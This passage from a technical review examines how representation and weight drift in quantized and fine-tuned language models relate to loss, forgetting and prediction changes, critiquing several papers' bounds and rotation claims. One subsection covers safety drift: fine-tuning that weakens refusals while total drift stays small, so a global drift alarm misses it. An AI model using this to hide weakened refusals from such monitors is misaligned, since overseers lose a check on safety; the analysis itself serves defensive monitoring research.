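The outputs of the two decoders therefore differ by (K_X − K_Y)z. This difference depends on the target, so the proof averages over random targets whose entries have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between inputs. The average squared difference, D², then equals ‖K_X − K_Y‖².

To bring in Procrustes distance, normalize X to XG_X^(−½)/√n, which has K_X as its kernel matrix, and do the same for Y. Let P be the Procrustes distance between the normalized matrices, and let α and β be the traces of K_X and K_Y. Then

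P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (2(α + β)P² − P⁴)/R.

R is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, which is roughly the number of directions in which the two kernel matrices differ. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values, divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The absolute values are needed because K_X − K_Y can have negative eigenvalues. The proof treats Procrustes distance as a Bures distance between kernel matrices and adapts an inequality from quantum information theory.

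The simplest case sets G_X to the identity times the total variance of X. Both traces are then 1, and P is the ordinary Procrustes distance at unit norm. For the square that the variant stretches by a factor of 2 along one axis, P² is 0.103. K_X has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.5, and K_Y has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2 in the same directions. Their difference has eigenvalues −0.3 and 0.3, so R is 2 and D² is 0.18. The bounds are 0.005 and 0.200, so D² is close to its upper limit. The base model's decoder has an average squared output of 0.5, so the outputs differ by about 60% of their typical size at a Procrustes angle of only 18.4 degrees.

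A large Procrustes distance can also occur with a small average difference. Suppose one direction has half the variance, a hundred others share the rest equally, and the variant replaces the patterns along those hundred directions with unrelated ones. P is then 1, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, but D is only 0.07, or about 14% of the typical output. The upper bound is enough to show that D is small here, because R is 200 and so D² can't exceed 0.015. D should always be compared with the size of the outputs, because both shrink as the variance spreads over more directions.

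These bounds have several limitations for monitoring drift:

- They apply to decoders trained separately on each model. If the variant only rotates its vectors, P and D are both zero even though a frozen probe may fail.
- They concern linear regression. The paper leaves classifiers for future research.
- The normalization depends on the decoder. For ridge regression, P is the distance between representations that have been partly stretched to even out their variances, so one can't insert the distance between the original matrices.
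- A real target isn't random. In the last example, a decoder for a property encoded in one of the hundred small directions would give a faint but correct signal on the base model and nothing useful on the variant.

If the target z is known, zᵀK_XK_Yz measures how much the two decoders agree on it, without averaging over targets. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of (K_XK_Y + K_YK_X)/2 give the best and worst agreement over all unit-length targets.

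### Predictions that change after retraining

Earlier work on word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, tried to connect distance with predictions. Engineers at three companies told Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020, *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*) that unwanted changes in predictions after retraining were one of their largest problems. In one case, adding 1% to the embeddings' training data changed 15% of the predictions on a sentiment task.

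In their main experiment, they trained embeddings on 2017 and 2018 copies of Wikipedia, trained the same kind of classifier on each set, and counted the test predictions that differed. Before training the classifiers, they rotated one set of embeddings onto the other, because this reduced the disagreement in preliminary tests. Each doubling of the memory per word, up to about 1,000 bits, also lowered the disagreement by 1.3 percentage points on average, but storing each number in more than 4 bits made little difference.

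Retraining the classifiers for every possible setting is expensive, so Leszczynski and colleagues looked for a distance that would predict the disagreement. Their eigenspace instability measure is based on linear regression without a penalty. If the columns of U_X are the left singular vectors of X, the fitted values for a target z are U_XU_Xᵀz, the projection of z onto the space those columns span. The predictions from X and Y therefore differ by (U_XU_Xᵀ − U_YU_Yᵀ)z. With uncorrelated targets and k columns in each matrix, the average squared difference, as a share of the target's average squared length, is

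2k(1 − input overlap)/n,

where input overlap is the average squared canonical correlation used earlier. The full measure gives more weight to directions with large eigenvalues in the two kernel matrices, on the assumption that real targets are more likely to lie along them. The paper's abstract describes the measure as a bound on disagreement, but for linear regression it equals the expected disagreement.

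The measure is zero for the stretched square because unpenalized regression can undo any invertible linear map. The decoders in the previous example couldn't undo the stretch, which is why their outputs differed so much. Whether a stretch counts as harmful therefore depends on how the classifier is trained.

The eigenspace measure correlated more strongly with the actual disagreement than most other measures did, including the average cosine distance between words after a Procrustes fit. When Leszczynski and colleagues used each measure to pick the more stable of two settings, the weaker measures led to up to 3.3 times as many errors. But a simple count of shared nearest neighbors, which has no theoretical basis, did about as well as the eigenspace measure. Its rank correlation with the disagreement was between 0.04 lower and 0.09 higher.

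These comparisons cover only changes in the embeddings' training data, size and precision, and every classifier was newly trained. Like CCA, the formula is useless when there are at least as many dimensions as inputs.

### Bounding the change in loss

A language model's output layer is a classifier, a d by V matrix H with one column for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying a final-layer vector by H gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. Lin and Sun derive an upper bound, called PRISM, on how much the average loss can differ between a base model and its variant.

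Let X and Y be the final-layer vectors of the base model and the variant, with one row per token to predict, and let H_X and H_Y be their output layers. For any orthogonal map Q, a hybrid model can feed the variant's mapped vectors YQ into H_X. The hybrid differs from the base model only in its vectors, and from the variant only in its output layer and the map. The difference in loss between the base model and the variant is at most the difference between the base model and the hybrid plus the difference between the hybrid and the variant.

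**Feature error.** If the correct token is c, the derivative of the loss with respect to the vector is

Σ pⱼ(hⱼ − h_c), summed over all tokens j other than c,

where pⱼ is the probability of token j and hⱼ is its column of H_X. The probabilities of the wrong tokens sum to at most 1, so the derivative can't be longer than K, the largest distance between any two columns of H_X. Moving a vector by a distance r therefore changes its loss by at most Kr. An average distance never exceeds the root-mean-square distance, so the average loss changes by at most K‖X − YQ‖/√n.

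The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct token, and its length is at most √2. The two output layers give scores that differ by Y(QH_X − H_Y), so the **head error** is at most √2‖Y(QH_X − H_Y)‖/√n. Differences between the output layers contribute only along directions in which the variant's vectors have a component.

Adding the two parts gives

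|change in loss| ≤ K‖X − YQ‖/√n + √2‖Y(QH_X − H_Y)‖/√n.

Lin and Sun normally use no rotation, so Q is the identity. The head error is then zero whenever the variant keeps the base model's output layer. This holds in their LoRA experiments and in two of the three quantization families they tested, but the third, GGUF, also quantizes the output layer. Their constant K is 2.61 for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the standard argument, based on the largest singular value of H_X, gives 133.8.

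### A worked example

The GGUF setting Q2_K stores most weights in about 2 bits. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, it raised the root-mean-square length of Llama-3.1-8B's vectors from 138.95 to 143.86. The unrotated similarity was 0.7751. By the identity given earlier, the mean squared movement is the sum of

- a scale part, (143.86 − 138.95)² ≈ 24, and
- a shape part, 2 × 138.95 × 143.86 × (1 − 0.7751) ≈ 9,000.

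The square root of the total is about 95, so the typical movement was two-thirds of the length of a base vector. Nearly all of this movement came from rearrangement or rotation rather than a change in overall length. Multiplying by K gives a feature error of 248, and the head error adds 20, for a bound of 268.

The measured change in loss was 0.37 nats per token (nats are the units when loss is computed with the natural logarithm). A bound of 268 nats rules out almost nothing, since guessing uniformly among Llama's 128,256 tokens gives a loss of 11.8 nats.

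This gap arises partly because the bound assumes the greatest possible sensitivity for every token. When a model confidently predicts the right token, moving its vector slightly has almost no effect on the loss. Loss increases for some tokens also cancel decreases for others in the average, but the bound counts every movement as if it increased the loss.

For the same reasons, the bound can't show that a variant is safe to release. It guarantees a loss change below 0.1 nats on Llama only if the root-mean-square movement is below 0.04, or about 0.03% of a vector's typical length. Converting the model from one 16-bit number format to another moved the vectors by about 2.3, sixty times that limit, but changed the loss by only 0.0017.

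### Ranking variants by the bound

A bound that greatly overestimates the change in loss can still rank variants correctly. Lin and Sun tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with five benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science), TriviaQA and SQuAD (short answers), and GSM8K (math word problems). For each model and benchmark, they computed the bound and the change in loss on the same 512 examples for about ten quantized variants, with 2 to 8 bits per weight. The rank correlation between the bound and the measured change averaged 0.875, ranging from 0.53 for Qwen on ARC to 1.00 for Qwen on SQuAD.

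They also fine-tuned Llama with LoRA on either TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, or BBQ, which tests for social bias. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and measured forgetting as the change in loss on the five other benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.831 over the ten combinations, and 0.958 for TruthfulQA alone. Results were similar for Qwen in eight of ten combinations. In the other two, forgetting hardly varied between most of the checkpoints, so there was little to rank.

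These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Drift and forgetting both tend to grow during a training run, so the number of training steps would probably also correlate highly with forgetting. Similarly, the number of bits explains much of the order among quantized variants. The bound does much worse on the harder test of comparing variants with the same number of bits. The table shows selected variants of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU.

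| Variant | Bits | Unrotated similarity | Bound | Measured change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 0.999 | 23 | 0.0002 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 0.977 | 98 | 0.036 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 0.930 | 137 | 0.142 |
| FP4 | 4 | 0.920 | 145 | 0.131 |
| NF4 | 4 | 0.913 | 155 | 0.075 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 0.775 | 268 | 0.366 |

NF4 and FP4 are 4-bit formats that differ in which 16 values a stored weight can take. NF4 has a higher bound than FP4 but only a little over half the change in loss. Ranking GPTQ, NF4 and FP4 by the bound gives exactly the reverse of their order by change in loss. Across the five benchmarks, the published values for Llama's four 4-bit variants give an average rank correlation of about 0.48. This figure is rough because each benchmark has only four variants, but it matters because people often compare variants to choose between formats of similar size.

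Large drift can also leave the average loss almost unchanged. In a further test on SQuAD with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, the 8-bit variant had a similarity of 0.997 and the 2-bit variant 0.813. The loss changed by 0.015 nats in one case and 0.014 in the other. This doesn't show that the 2-bit variant was equally good, because large changes on individual tokens may have canceled out.

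The bound ranked variants no better than older measures. Averaged over the ten combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlations with the change in loss were:

| Measure | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CKA | 0.899 |
| SVCCA | 0.899 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.898 |
| PRISM bound, no rotation | 0.875 |
| PRISM bound, fitted rotation | 0.906 |

No difference between the older measures and the PRISM scores was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The variants of one model differ mostly in how much quantization distorts their vectors, so any measure that grows with the distortion ranks them in nearly the same order. The benchmark comparisons described earlier used models that differ in more ways, which may be why the choice of measure mattered more there.

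### Why not just measure the loss?

The run that produces the variant's vectors also produces its loss, so someone with labeled text can measure the change in loss directly. Lin and Sun give three reasons to compute the bound anyway.

One advantage is that it needs less data. They ranked Llama's variants using only 8 sequences per benchmark and compared each ranking with the one given by the loss on all 512. The rank correlation was 0.93 for the bound with a fitted rotation, 0.90 for CKA, and only 0.80 for the loss on the same 8 sequences. The loss needed 128 sequences to match the bound. SVCCA failed completely with 8 sequences because there were usually fewer tokens than dimensions. The advantage is smaller for Qwen, where the bound reached 0.83 with 8 sequences and the loss did better with 32. The bound also didn't improve with more data on either model, so anyone who can collect a few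 hundred labeled examples is better off measuring the loss.

The bound also helps with diagnosis because it separates changes in length, arrangement and the output layer. For example, when GGUF stored Qwen3-8B in 6 bits, the feature error on SQuAD was 27 and the head error was 77. A different 8-bit method that left the output layer unchanged had a total bound of 42. This suggests keeping the output layer at full precision, although Lin and Sun did not test that fix.

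The diagnosis needs checking, because the two parts of the bound can overestimate the damage by different factors. A head error that makes up three-quarters of the bound may account for much more or much less than three-quarters of the change in loss. An engineer can check this directly using the hybrid from the proof: give the variant the base model's output layer, run it again and measure how much of the lost performance returns.

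The third reason is that training can reduce the shape part of the bound directly, so that part can serve as a penalty during fine-tuning.

### Penalizing drift during training

If drift causes forgetting, penalizing drift should reduce forgetting. Lin and Sun tested this by adding λ(1 − s) to the fine-tuning loss, where s is the unrotated similarity between the current vectors and the base model's vectors on 32 fixed sequences. The sequences came from a held-out part of the fine-tuning task, not from the benchmarks used to measure forgetting. They compared the penalty with experience replay, which here meant adding the ordinary loss on the same 32 sequences.

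The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on TruthfulQA. Forgetting is the absolute change in loss, so lower is better.

| Benchmark | No penalty | Replay | Shape penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| MMLU | 0.134 | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| SQuAD | 1.337 | 1.191 | 1.054 |
| TriviaQA | 2.583 | 2.388 | 2.124 |
| GSM8K | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| Mean | 0.843 | 0.764 | 0.681 |

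The shape penalty reduced average forgetting by 19%, and replay reduced it by 9%. SQuAD and TriviaQA dominate these averages, but replay did slightly better on ARC and MMLU. In a separate comparison with three random seeds, average forgetting was 0.68 with the shape penalty and at least 0.75 with two methods that keep the weights close to their original values. The model trained with the shape penalty also had the lowest loss on the fine-tuning task, so it hadn't avoided forgetting by learning less.

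The penalty didn't help in the other settings. On Qwen3-8B there was little forgetting to prevent, and neither method changed it by more than the noise. On Llama fine-tuned on BBQ, average forgetting was slightly worse with the penalty than without it. The individual benchmarks show why a better similarity isn't always a better outcome:

| Llama fine-tuned on BBQ | Similarity, no penalty | Similarity, with penalty | Forgetting, no penalty | Forgetting, with penalty |
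|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.880 | 0.976 | 0.078 | 0.154 |
| MMLU | 0.874 | 0.976 | 0.353 | 0.500 |

The penalty removed about 80% of the drift, as measured by 1 − s. But the loss on ARC changed about twice as much as before, and the loss on MMLU changed about 40% more. Most of the drift it removed had evidently been harmless, and the smaller drift that remained did more damage. A correlation between drift and loss across checkpoints therefore doesn't establish that reducing the drift will reduce the loss.

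### Total drift and harmful answers

Average loss can also miss changes that matter. A model may predict ordinary text as well as before yet answer dangerous requests it used to refuse. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning weakened refusals even though the training data was harmless. A team that fine-tunes a model on medical or legal text may therefore want a drift alarm that also detects a loss of safety.

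Total drift seems to be a poor basis for such an alarm. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size of representation drift tracks harmful answers, and found that the share of harmful answers rose several-fold while total drift stayed nearly constant. The harmful models had also drifted less than models fine-tuned on harmless tasks, so an alarm based on total drift could have flagged the harmless models and missed the harmful ones.

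Lu and colleagues' result shows that a small total distance doesn't prove a model is still safe. They studied adversarial conditions, so we can't infer from their result how often ordinary fine-tuning makes a model unsafe without much drift.

A global distance can miss a small change that strongly affects behaviour, because it averages over all directions. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse depends mainly on one direction in a 4,096-dimensional layer. A harmless update that moves each vector by 10 units, spread evenly over all directions, moves it only 0.16 units along the refusal direction. An update that moves each vector by 5 units entirely along the refusal direction has half the total distance but moves the vectors about 32 times as far in the direction that affects refusals.

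Averaging over inputs also dilutes a shift confined to a few of them. If 10 of 1,000 test inputs are dangerous requests, and an update moves those 10 vectors by 10 units each and leaves the rest in place, the root-mean-square movement is 1. A harmless update that moves every vector by 2 units would have twice the root-mean-square movement. Using only dangerous requests as inputs removes this dilution, but not the dilution over directions.

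Even when a shift is measured on the right inputs and in the right directions, its size may not match its effect on refusals, because refusing is close to a yes-or-no outcome. A small movement can change the whole reply if the request's vector lies near the point where the model switches from refusing to answering, while another request's vector may move much further without any visible effect.

Researchers disagree about how few directions refusal depends on. Seth and colleagues describe evidence that it depends on a low-dimensional structure in the weights and a single direction in the activations, which weakens as safety declines. They also cite a study that found that changes affecting safety can't be cleanly separated from changes affecting general ability. If that study is right, monitoring one refusal direction would also miss some failures.

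Distances may still be useful when measured on the right inputs and at the right layer. Lu and colleagues propose a defense that penalizes how far the final-layer vectors for a few dangerous requests move during fine-tuning. In their main tests, about 6% of the model's answers were harmful with this defense, compared with 71% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The same distance might not work as an alarm, though, because a model can become unsafe in ways that don't show up on those few requests.

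Testing refusals directly is safer. Seth and colleagues measure the severity of safety drift as the fall in a model's average refusal rate across seven benchmarks, without using vector distances. They use several benchmarks because results can vary widely between them, even within one family of models. They separately report how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

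## Following subspaces through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its activations. Researchers have measured subspaces of both, and the two can point in different directions. Suppose a layer doubles an input's first coordinate and leaves the second alone, so the main direction of its weight matrix is axis 1. If the inputs have variance 1 along axis 1 and 9 along axis 2, the outputs have variances 4 and 9, so the main direction of the activations is axis 2. A different set of inputs could change the activations' main direction without any training.

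Most of the results below concern weights. Several papers claim, on evidence that is weaker than it first appears, that fine-tuning damages a model's general abilities by rotating the singular vectors of its weight matrices. If they are right, the angle of rotation would be a useful warning sign.

### Forgetting and recovery in a card game

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers often run SFT first, then RL. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv et al., 2025) and *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan et al., 2025), written by overlapping groups, followed two models through both stages. OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.

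The models were Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-7B, and training could change all their weights. The main task was a card game in which the model had to combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. To test whether the arithmetic skill carried over to a new rule, the researchers then counted these cards as 11, 12 and 13.

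Accuracy under the training rule rose throughout SFT. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early and then fell, and RL restored much of the loss. The earlier paper gives these figures for the changed rule:

| Model | Early peak in SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

The percentages fit a test set of 234 problems, the size the later paper reports. Llama therefore went from 41 correct answers to 21 and back up to 36, a substantial change. Qwen went from 46 to 40 and back to 46, and a difference of six problems could easily be chance.

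A wider test makes Qwen's recovery more believable. Jin and colleagues started RL from 16 SFT checkpoints, using another RL algorithm. RL raised accuracy under the changed rule by about 3 points on average for checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, with gains at every one. It lowered accuracy for every earlier and later checkpoint. They suggest that RL needs both rewarded and unrewarded answers to learn from, and that a model that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds produces too few of one kind.

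### Swapping singular values and singular vectors

To find out what had changed, Jin and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of the query, key and value matrices, which control how tokens exchange information, and of the matrices in the feed-forward layers. They then built two kinds of hybrid from two checkpoints. One combined the singular values from the early peak with the singular vectors from the end of SFT, and the other did the reverse.

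Restoring the old singular values had almost no effect on accuracy under either rule, but restoring the old singular vectors had large effects. Llama and Qwen both lost accuracy under the training rule. Under the changed rule, Llama regained accuracy, while Qwen's accuracy hardly changed.

The earlier paper includes the opposite test, which puts the singular vectors from the end of SFT into the model after RL. Llama's accuracy under the changed rule fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, while Qwen's fell only from 19.8% to 19.0%, a difference of about two problems. Jin and colleagues call this a causal validation of rotation's role.

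These experiments intervene on the weights and measure the result, but they don't isolate rotation. The product UᵀΔW V expresses the change in a weight matrix in the coordinates of its old singular vectors. To a first approximation, the diagonal entries change the singular values and the off-diagonal entries rotate the singular vectors. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 entries on the diagonal and almost 16.8 million off it. If the update were random noise, the diagonal would hold about 0.02% of its squared Frobenius norm, so the singular values would hardly change and nearly all of the update would appear as rotation.

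Both papers report that singular values in the attention matrices changed by no more than about 0.005 and present this as a sign that fine-tuning works through rotation. But almost any small update would give the same pattern.

The swaps have the same problem. Restoring the old singular values undoes a tiny part of the update, while restoring all the old singular vectors undoes nearly all of it and makes each matrix almost identical to the one at the early peak. We would expect restoring the vectors to bring back Llama's accuracy, whatever property of the update had lowered it. In the opposite test, Llama scored 10.6%, close to its 9.0% at the end of SFT, which we would expect if the swap had mostly turned it back into that model.

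Partial swaps are more informative because they can locate the damage. Jin and colleagues restored the leading singular vectors in steps, from the first 64 up to the full set. Llama's accuracy under the changed rule recovered as they restored the first 768 vectors, and again as they restored the last 1,024. Layers showed a similar pattern, with recovery over the first 10 and the last 5. They conclude that the general ability depends on both ends of the singular value spectrum and on the first and last layers of the network.

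The steps were cumulative, though, so restoring the last 1,024 vectors completed the restoration of the whole matrix. The recovery at that point doesn't show what restoring only those vectors would do.

Some of the accuracy lost at intermediate ranks may also come from the cut itself. If two singular values are nearly equal and their vectors swap order between checkpoints, restoring only the higher-ranked vector gives a matrix in which one direction appears twice and the other is missing.

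The earlier paper claims that restoring the top 20% of directions, or the first 25% of layers, recovers 70 to 80% of performance under the changed rule. That figure is presumably a share of the lost performance, because Qwen still had 87% of its peak accuracy before any restoration.

### Angles that match unrelated matrices

Both papers also measured principal angles between the singular vectors of the base and fine-tuned models. For the key matrix of the first layer, Jin and colleagues report angles that start at 25 to 30 degrees and rise steadily to 90, with the curves for SFT and RL coinciding. The earlier paper reports the same range for a feed-forward matrix in the first layer, and concludes that both kinds of training rotate the weights in virtually the same way.

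These angles are almost exactly what two unrelated matrices would give. Random matrix theory provides the smallest principal angle between two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space when both numbers are large and k is at most d/2:

sin θ = 1 − 2k/d.

Llama's key matrix is 1,024 by 4,096. Its 1,024 left singular vectors span their whole space, so they always give angles of zero. Only the right singular vectors can show a difference. These span 1,024 of 4,096 dimensions, so sin θ = 0.5 and the smallest angle is 30 degrees. The feed-forward matrix is 14,336 by 4,096, so its left singular vectors span 4,096 of 14,336 dimensions and the smallest angle is 25.4 degrees. In both cases the other angles rise almost in a straight line to 90 degrees, as in the published curves.

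A calculation error, such as comparing matrices from different layers, seems more likely than fine-tuning having turned these subspaces so far that nothing of their original position remained. Such a large rotation is hard to believe when the learning rate was one millionth and the singular values barely changed. An error of this kind would make the SFT and RL curves coincide regardless of what the training had done.

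The curve always rises from small angles to large ones because the calculation sorts principal angles by size. The earlier paper takes this rise as evidence that training preserves the leading singular vectors and redefines the later ones, but the tenth principal angle doesn't belong to the tenth singular vector.

A table in the later paper reports far smaller rotations. It compares right singular subspaces of increasing size with those of the base model, after both ordinary SFT and a protected version of it.

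| Number of leading singular vectors | Ordinary SFT | Protected SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00° | 0.00° |
| 32 | 0.69° | 0.00° |
| 128 | 0.75° | 0.00° |
| 384 | 0.88° | 0.70° |
| 512 | 13.9° | 11.8° |

For the RL stage, the rotations are between 0.3 and 1.0 degrees at every size. Jin and colleagues don't reconcile these figures with the earlier curves. The jump at 512 may come from a small gap between neighboring singular values, the problem described earlier for eigenvalues. If the table is right and describes a similar run, the leading directions of the weights moved by less than 1 degree while Llama lost about half of its accuracy under the changed rule.

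### Training with the leading directions protected

Researchers can test whether rotation matters by swapping parts of a finished model, or by preventing the rotation during training and checking whether the model forgets less.

Protected SFT does this by removing part of each gradient step. If U_k and V_k contain the leading k left and right singular vectors and G is the gradient, the step uses

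(I − U_kU_kᵀ) G (I − V_kV_kᵀ).

The protection method deletes every component of the gradient that reads from a protected input direction or writes to a protected output direction. Jin and colleagues tested it on the card game at 12 checkpoints. With protection, accuracy under the changed rule was higher at nine checkpoints, lower at two and equal at one. The average gain was 1.6 points, or about four problems out of 234. Accuracy under the training rule was only 0.3 points lower on average, so the gain did not come merely from the protected model learning less.

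However, besides blocking rotation, the projection prevents the protected singular values from changing and the protected directions from mixing with one another. The gain therefore can't be attributed to preventing a rotation of less than 1 degree. Jin and colleagues also describe the method as preliminary.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a softer version with larger tests. Instead of deleting part of the gradient, it adds this penalty to the training loss for each selected weight matrix W:

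λ‖U_kᵀ(W − W₀)V_k‖²,

where W₀ is the original matrix and k is normally 768. The penalty covers the part of the update that leads from protected input directions to protected output directions.

Despite the method's name, this penalty can be zero even when the leading singular vectors rotate. Suppose W₀ is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and k = 1. If training puts 1 in both off-diagonal positions, the leading singular vectors turn by 22.5 degrees, but the penalty is zero. If training only raises the 3 to 4, the singular vectors don't turn, but the penalty is λ. The penalty therefore limits rotation among the protected directions and changes in their singular values, but it doesn't directly limit how far the protected subspace as a whole can turn.

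The study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics and measured rotation in each layer's four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices. Rotation was smaller with the penalty in most layers of all three models. Some of this reduction follows directly from the penalty, because the plots by rank cover at most 512 directions, all of which are among the 768 protected ones.

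The table shows average scores on mathematics and on six benchmarks of other abilities, including science, instruction following and safety. Each score is an average over several answers per question.

| Model | Test | Original | Ordinary SFT | SFT with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Mathematics | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| Llama 8B | Other abilities | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 7B | Mathematics | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
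| Qwen 7B | Other abilities | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen 3B | Mathematics | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen 3B | Other abilities | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

The penalty prevented about half of the drop in Qwen 7B's average on other abilities and about a quarter of the drop in Qwen 3B's. Llama's average rose during ordinary SFT, so there was no drop to prevent. After further RL training, all three models scored 1.1 to 1.4 points higher on other abilities if they had started from penalized rather than ordinary SFT.

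Differences this small should be interpreted cautiously, because the penalty's advantage on Llama's other abilities fell from 3.6 points to 0.1 when the researchers scored four answers per question instead of one.

The study also varied the number of protected directions, which helps to test whether the leading ones are special. These are the results for Qwen 7B, with one answer per question for other abilities:

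| Protected directions | Mathematics | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SFT) | 37.8 | 51.1 |
| 256 | 38.6 | 52.9 |
| 768 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| 2,048 | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| All 3,584 | 37.1 | 55.2 |
| Original model | 36.5 | 55.3 |

When all directions are protected, the penalty is the squared distance between the new and old weights and does not depend on the singular vectors. This version preserved other abilities best, almost at the original model's level, but learned the least mathematics. So limiting how far the weights move, regardless of direction, is enough to prevent forgetting in Qwen.

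Some evidence still suggests that the leading directions matter more than the rest. In a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, protecting 768 directions penalizes only 4.6% of the entries, yet it prevented about half of the loss. But the sweep always starts from the largest singular values. Protecting a randomly chosen block of the same size would show whether the block's position matters or whether penalizing any similar share of the entries would help as much.

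### A main subspace that barely moves

*CERSA* (Ge, Geng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite observation, reporting that the principal subspaces of the weights are 99% to 99.99% similar before and after full fine-tuning in most of the tasks examined. The experiments used the image classifier ViT-Large and the language model DeBERTaV3-base. The similarity score comes from the original LoRA paper and equals subspace overlap when both subspaces have the same dimension.

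If all directions turn by the same angle, an overlap of 0.99 corresponds to 5.7 degrees and 0.9999 to 0.57 degrees. With 287 directions, a typical number in these experiments, an overlap of 0.99 could also mean that nearly three turned by 90 degrees while the others stayed in place. Unrelated subspaces would overlap by 0.1 to 0.5, because keeping 90% to 95% of the squared singular values takes 10% to 50% of the dimensions. The measured overlaps are far above this chance level.

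Singular vectors can rotate while the subspaces they span stay fixed. If W is approximately U_k S V_kᵀ, where S is a k by k matrix, then changing S can rotate the singular vectors within the column spaces of U_k and V_k. The fine-tuning method CERSA relies on this. It discards the small singular values of each selected matrix, freezes U_k and V_k, and trains only S, which saves memory.

This makes CERSA a test of whether a model must move its main subspaces to learn a new task. On eight image datasets, ViT-Large averaged 90.6% with CERSA and 90.2% with full fine-tuning. On eight language tasks, DeBERTaV3 scored 89.5 with CERSA and 88.3 with full fine-tuning. Moving the main subspaces was evidently unnecessary for these tasks.

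Ge and colleagues also varied what the training could change. These averages cover three of the image datasets, with the method applied to the query, key and value matrices:

| Share of squared singular values kept | Part that training could change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | All of S | 90.6% |
| 95% | All of S | 91.0% |
| 90% | All of S | 90.7% |
| 90% | Only the singular values | 90.0% |
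| 50% | All of S | 88.2% |

The fourth row is especially relevant to the card-game results. Training only the singular values prevents any rotation in these matrices, but lowered performance by only 0.7 points. Singular values usually change little during fine-tuning, but that doesn't mean a model can't learn by changing them.

In another comparison, training large components gave 90.1% accuracy and training an equal number of small ones gave 89.1%, so the choice of components mattered only slightly.

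All these figures measure accuracy on the task the model was trained for. They don't measure the loss of other abilities, which was the concern in the card game and mathematics experiments. Ge and colleagues also expect the method to do worse on tasks far from anything in the model's original training, where moving the main subspaces may be necessary.

### When an angle affects the outputs

The effect of rotating a singular direction depends on its singular value. Suppose a weight matrix has one singular value of 10 and another of 0.1. Rotating the output direction of the small one by 90 degrees changes the output for a unit input along its input direction by 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. Rotating the output direction of the large one by only 2 degrees changes the corresponding output by about 0.35. Ranking the rotations by angle alone would therefore put the one with the smaller effect first.

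The CERSA results support this for small singular values. Discarding the smallest components, which together held 5% of the sum of squared singular values, removed at least half of the directions without lowering accuracy after fine-tuning. If the model doesn't need those directions, rotating them should have little effect on the same task. Rotation could still affect a rarer ability that depends on one of them, and the effect could be larger when the model's remaining weights can't adjust.

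The damage from a weight change also depends on the layer's inputs, as with the LoRA corrections discussed earlier. Multiplying the change in a weight matrix by the layer's actual inputs therefore gives a better idea of the damage than the subspace angles do.

Some large rotations have no effect, because other weights undo them, as in the rotated models described earlier. In a transformer, for example, each attention head's output matrix can undo a rotation of that head's value vectors.

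An appendix to the earlier card-game paper uses paired rotations like these to argue that training naturally prefers to rotate singular vectors, because changing singular values would be more costly. The argument has several gaps:

- It treats the cost of a rotation of size η as proportional to η² and the cost of changing a singular value by η as proportional to η. The squared size of the update is proportional to η² in both cases.
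- A rotation that leaves the outputs unchanged doesn't reduce the task loss, so the gradient of that loss gives the model no push toward it. Random noise could still produce such a rotation, as in Pashakhanloo's experiments on continued training.
- The paper applies the same argument to feed-forward layers, where a nonlinear function sits between the two matrices. A general rotation doesn't pass through that function unchanged, so the second matrix can't undo it.

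### Evidence from activations

Jin and colleagues projected the activations for 300 prompts under each rule onto two principal components. RL moved the activations slightly further from the early checkpoint where accuracy peaked, even though accuracy recovered. This does not fit the explanation that SFT causes forgetting by moving a model's representations and RL reverses it by moving them back, since RL should then reduce that distance. Qwen's activations moved less than Llama's.

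This counts against the earlier paper's proposal, based on weights, that RL simply reverses the earlier drift. The evidence is limited because these are distances on a two-dimensional plot. Still, RL may have found another arrangement of the vectors that works about as well.

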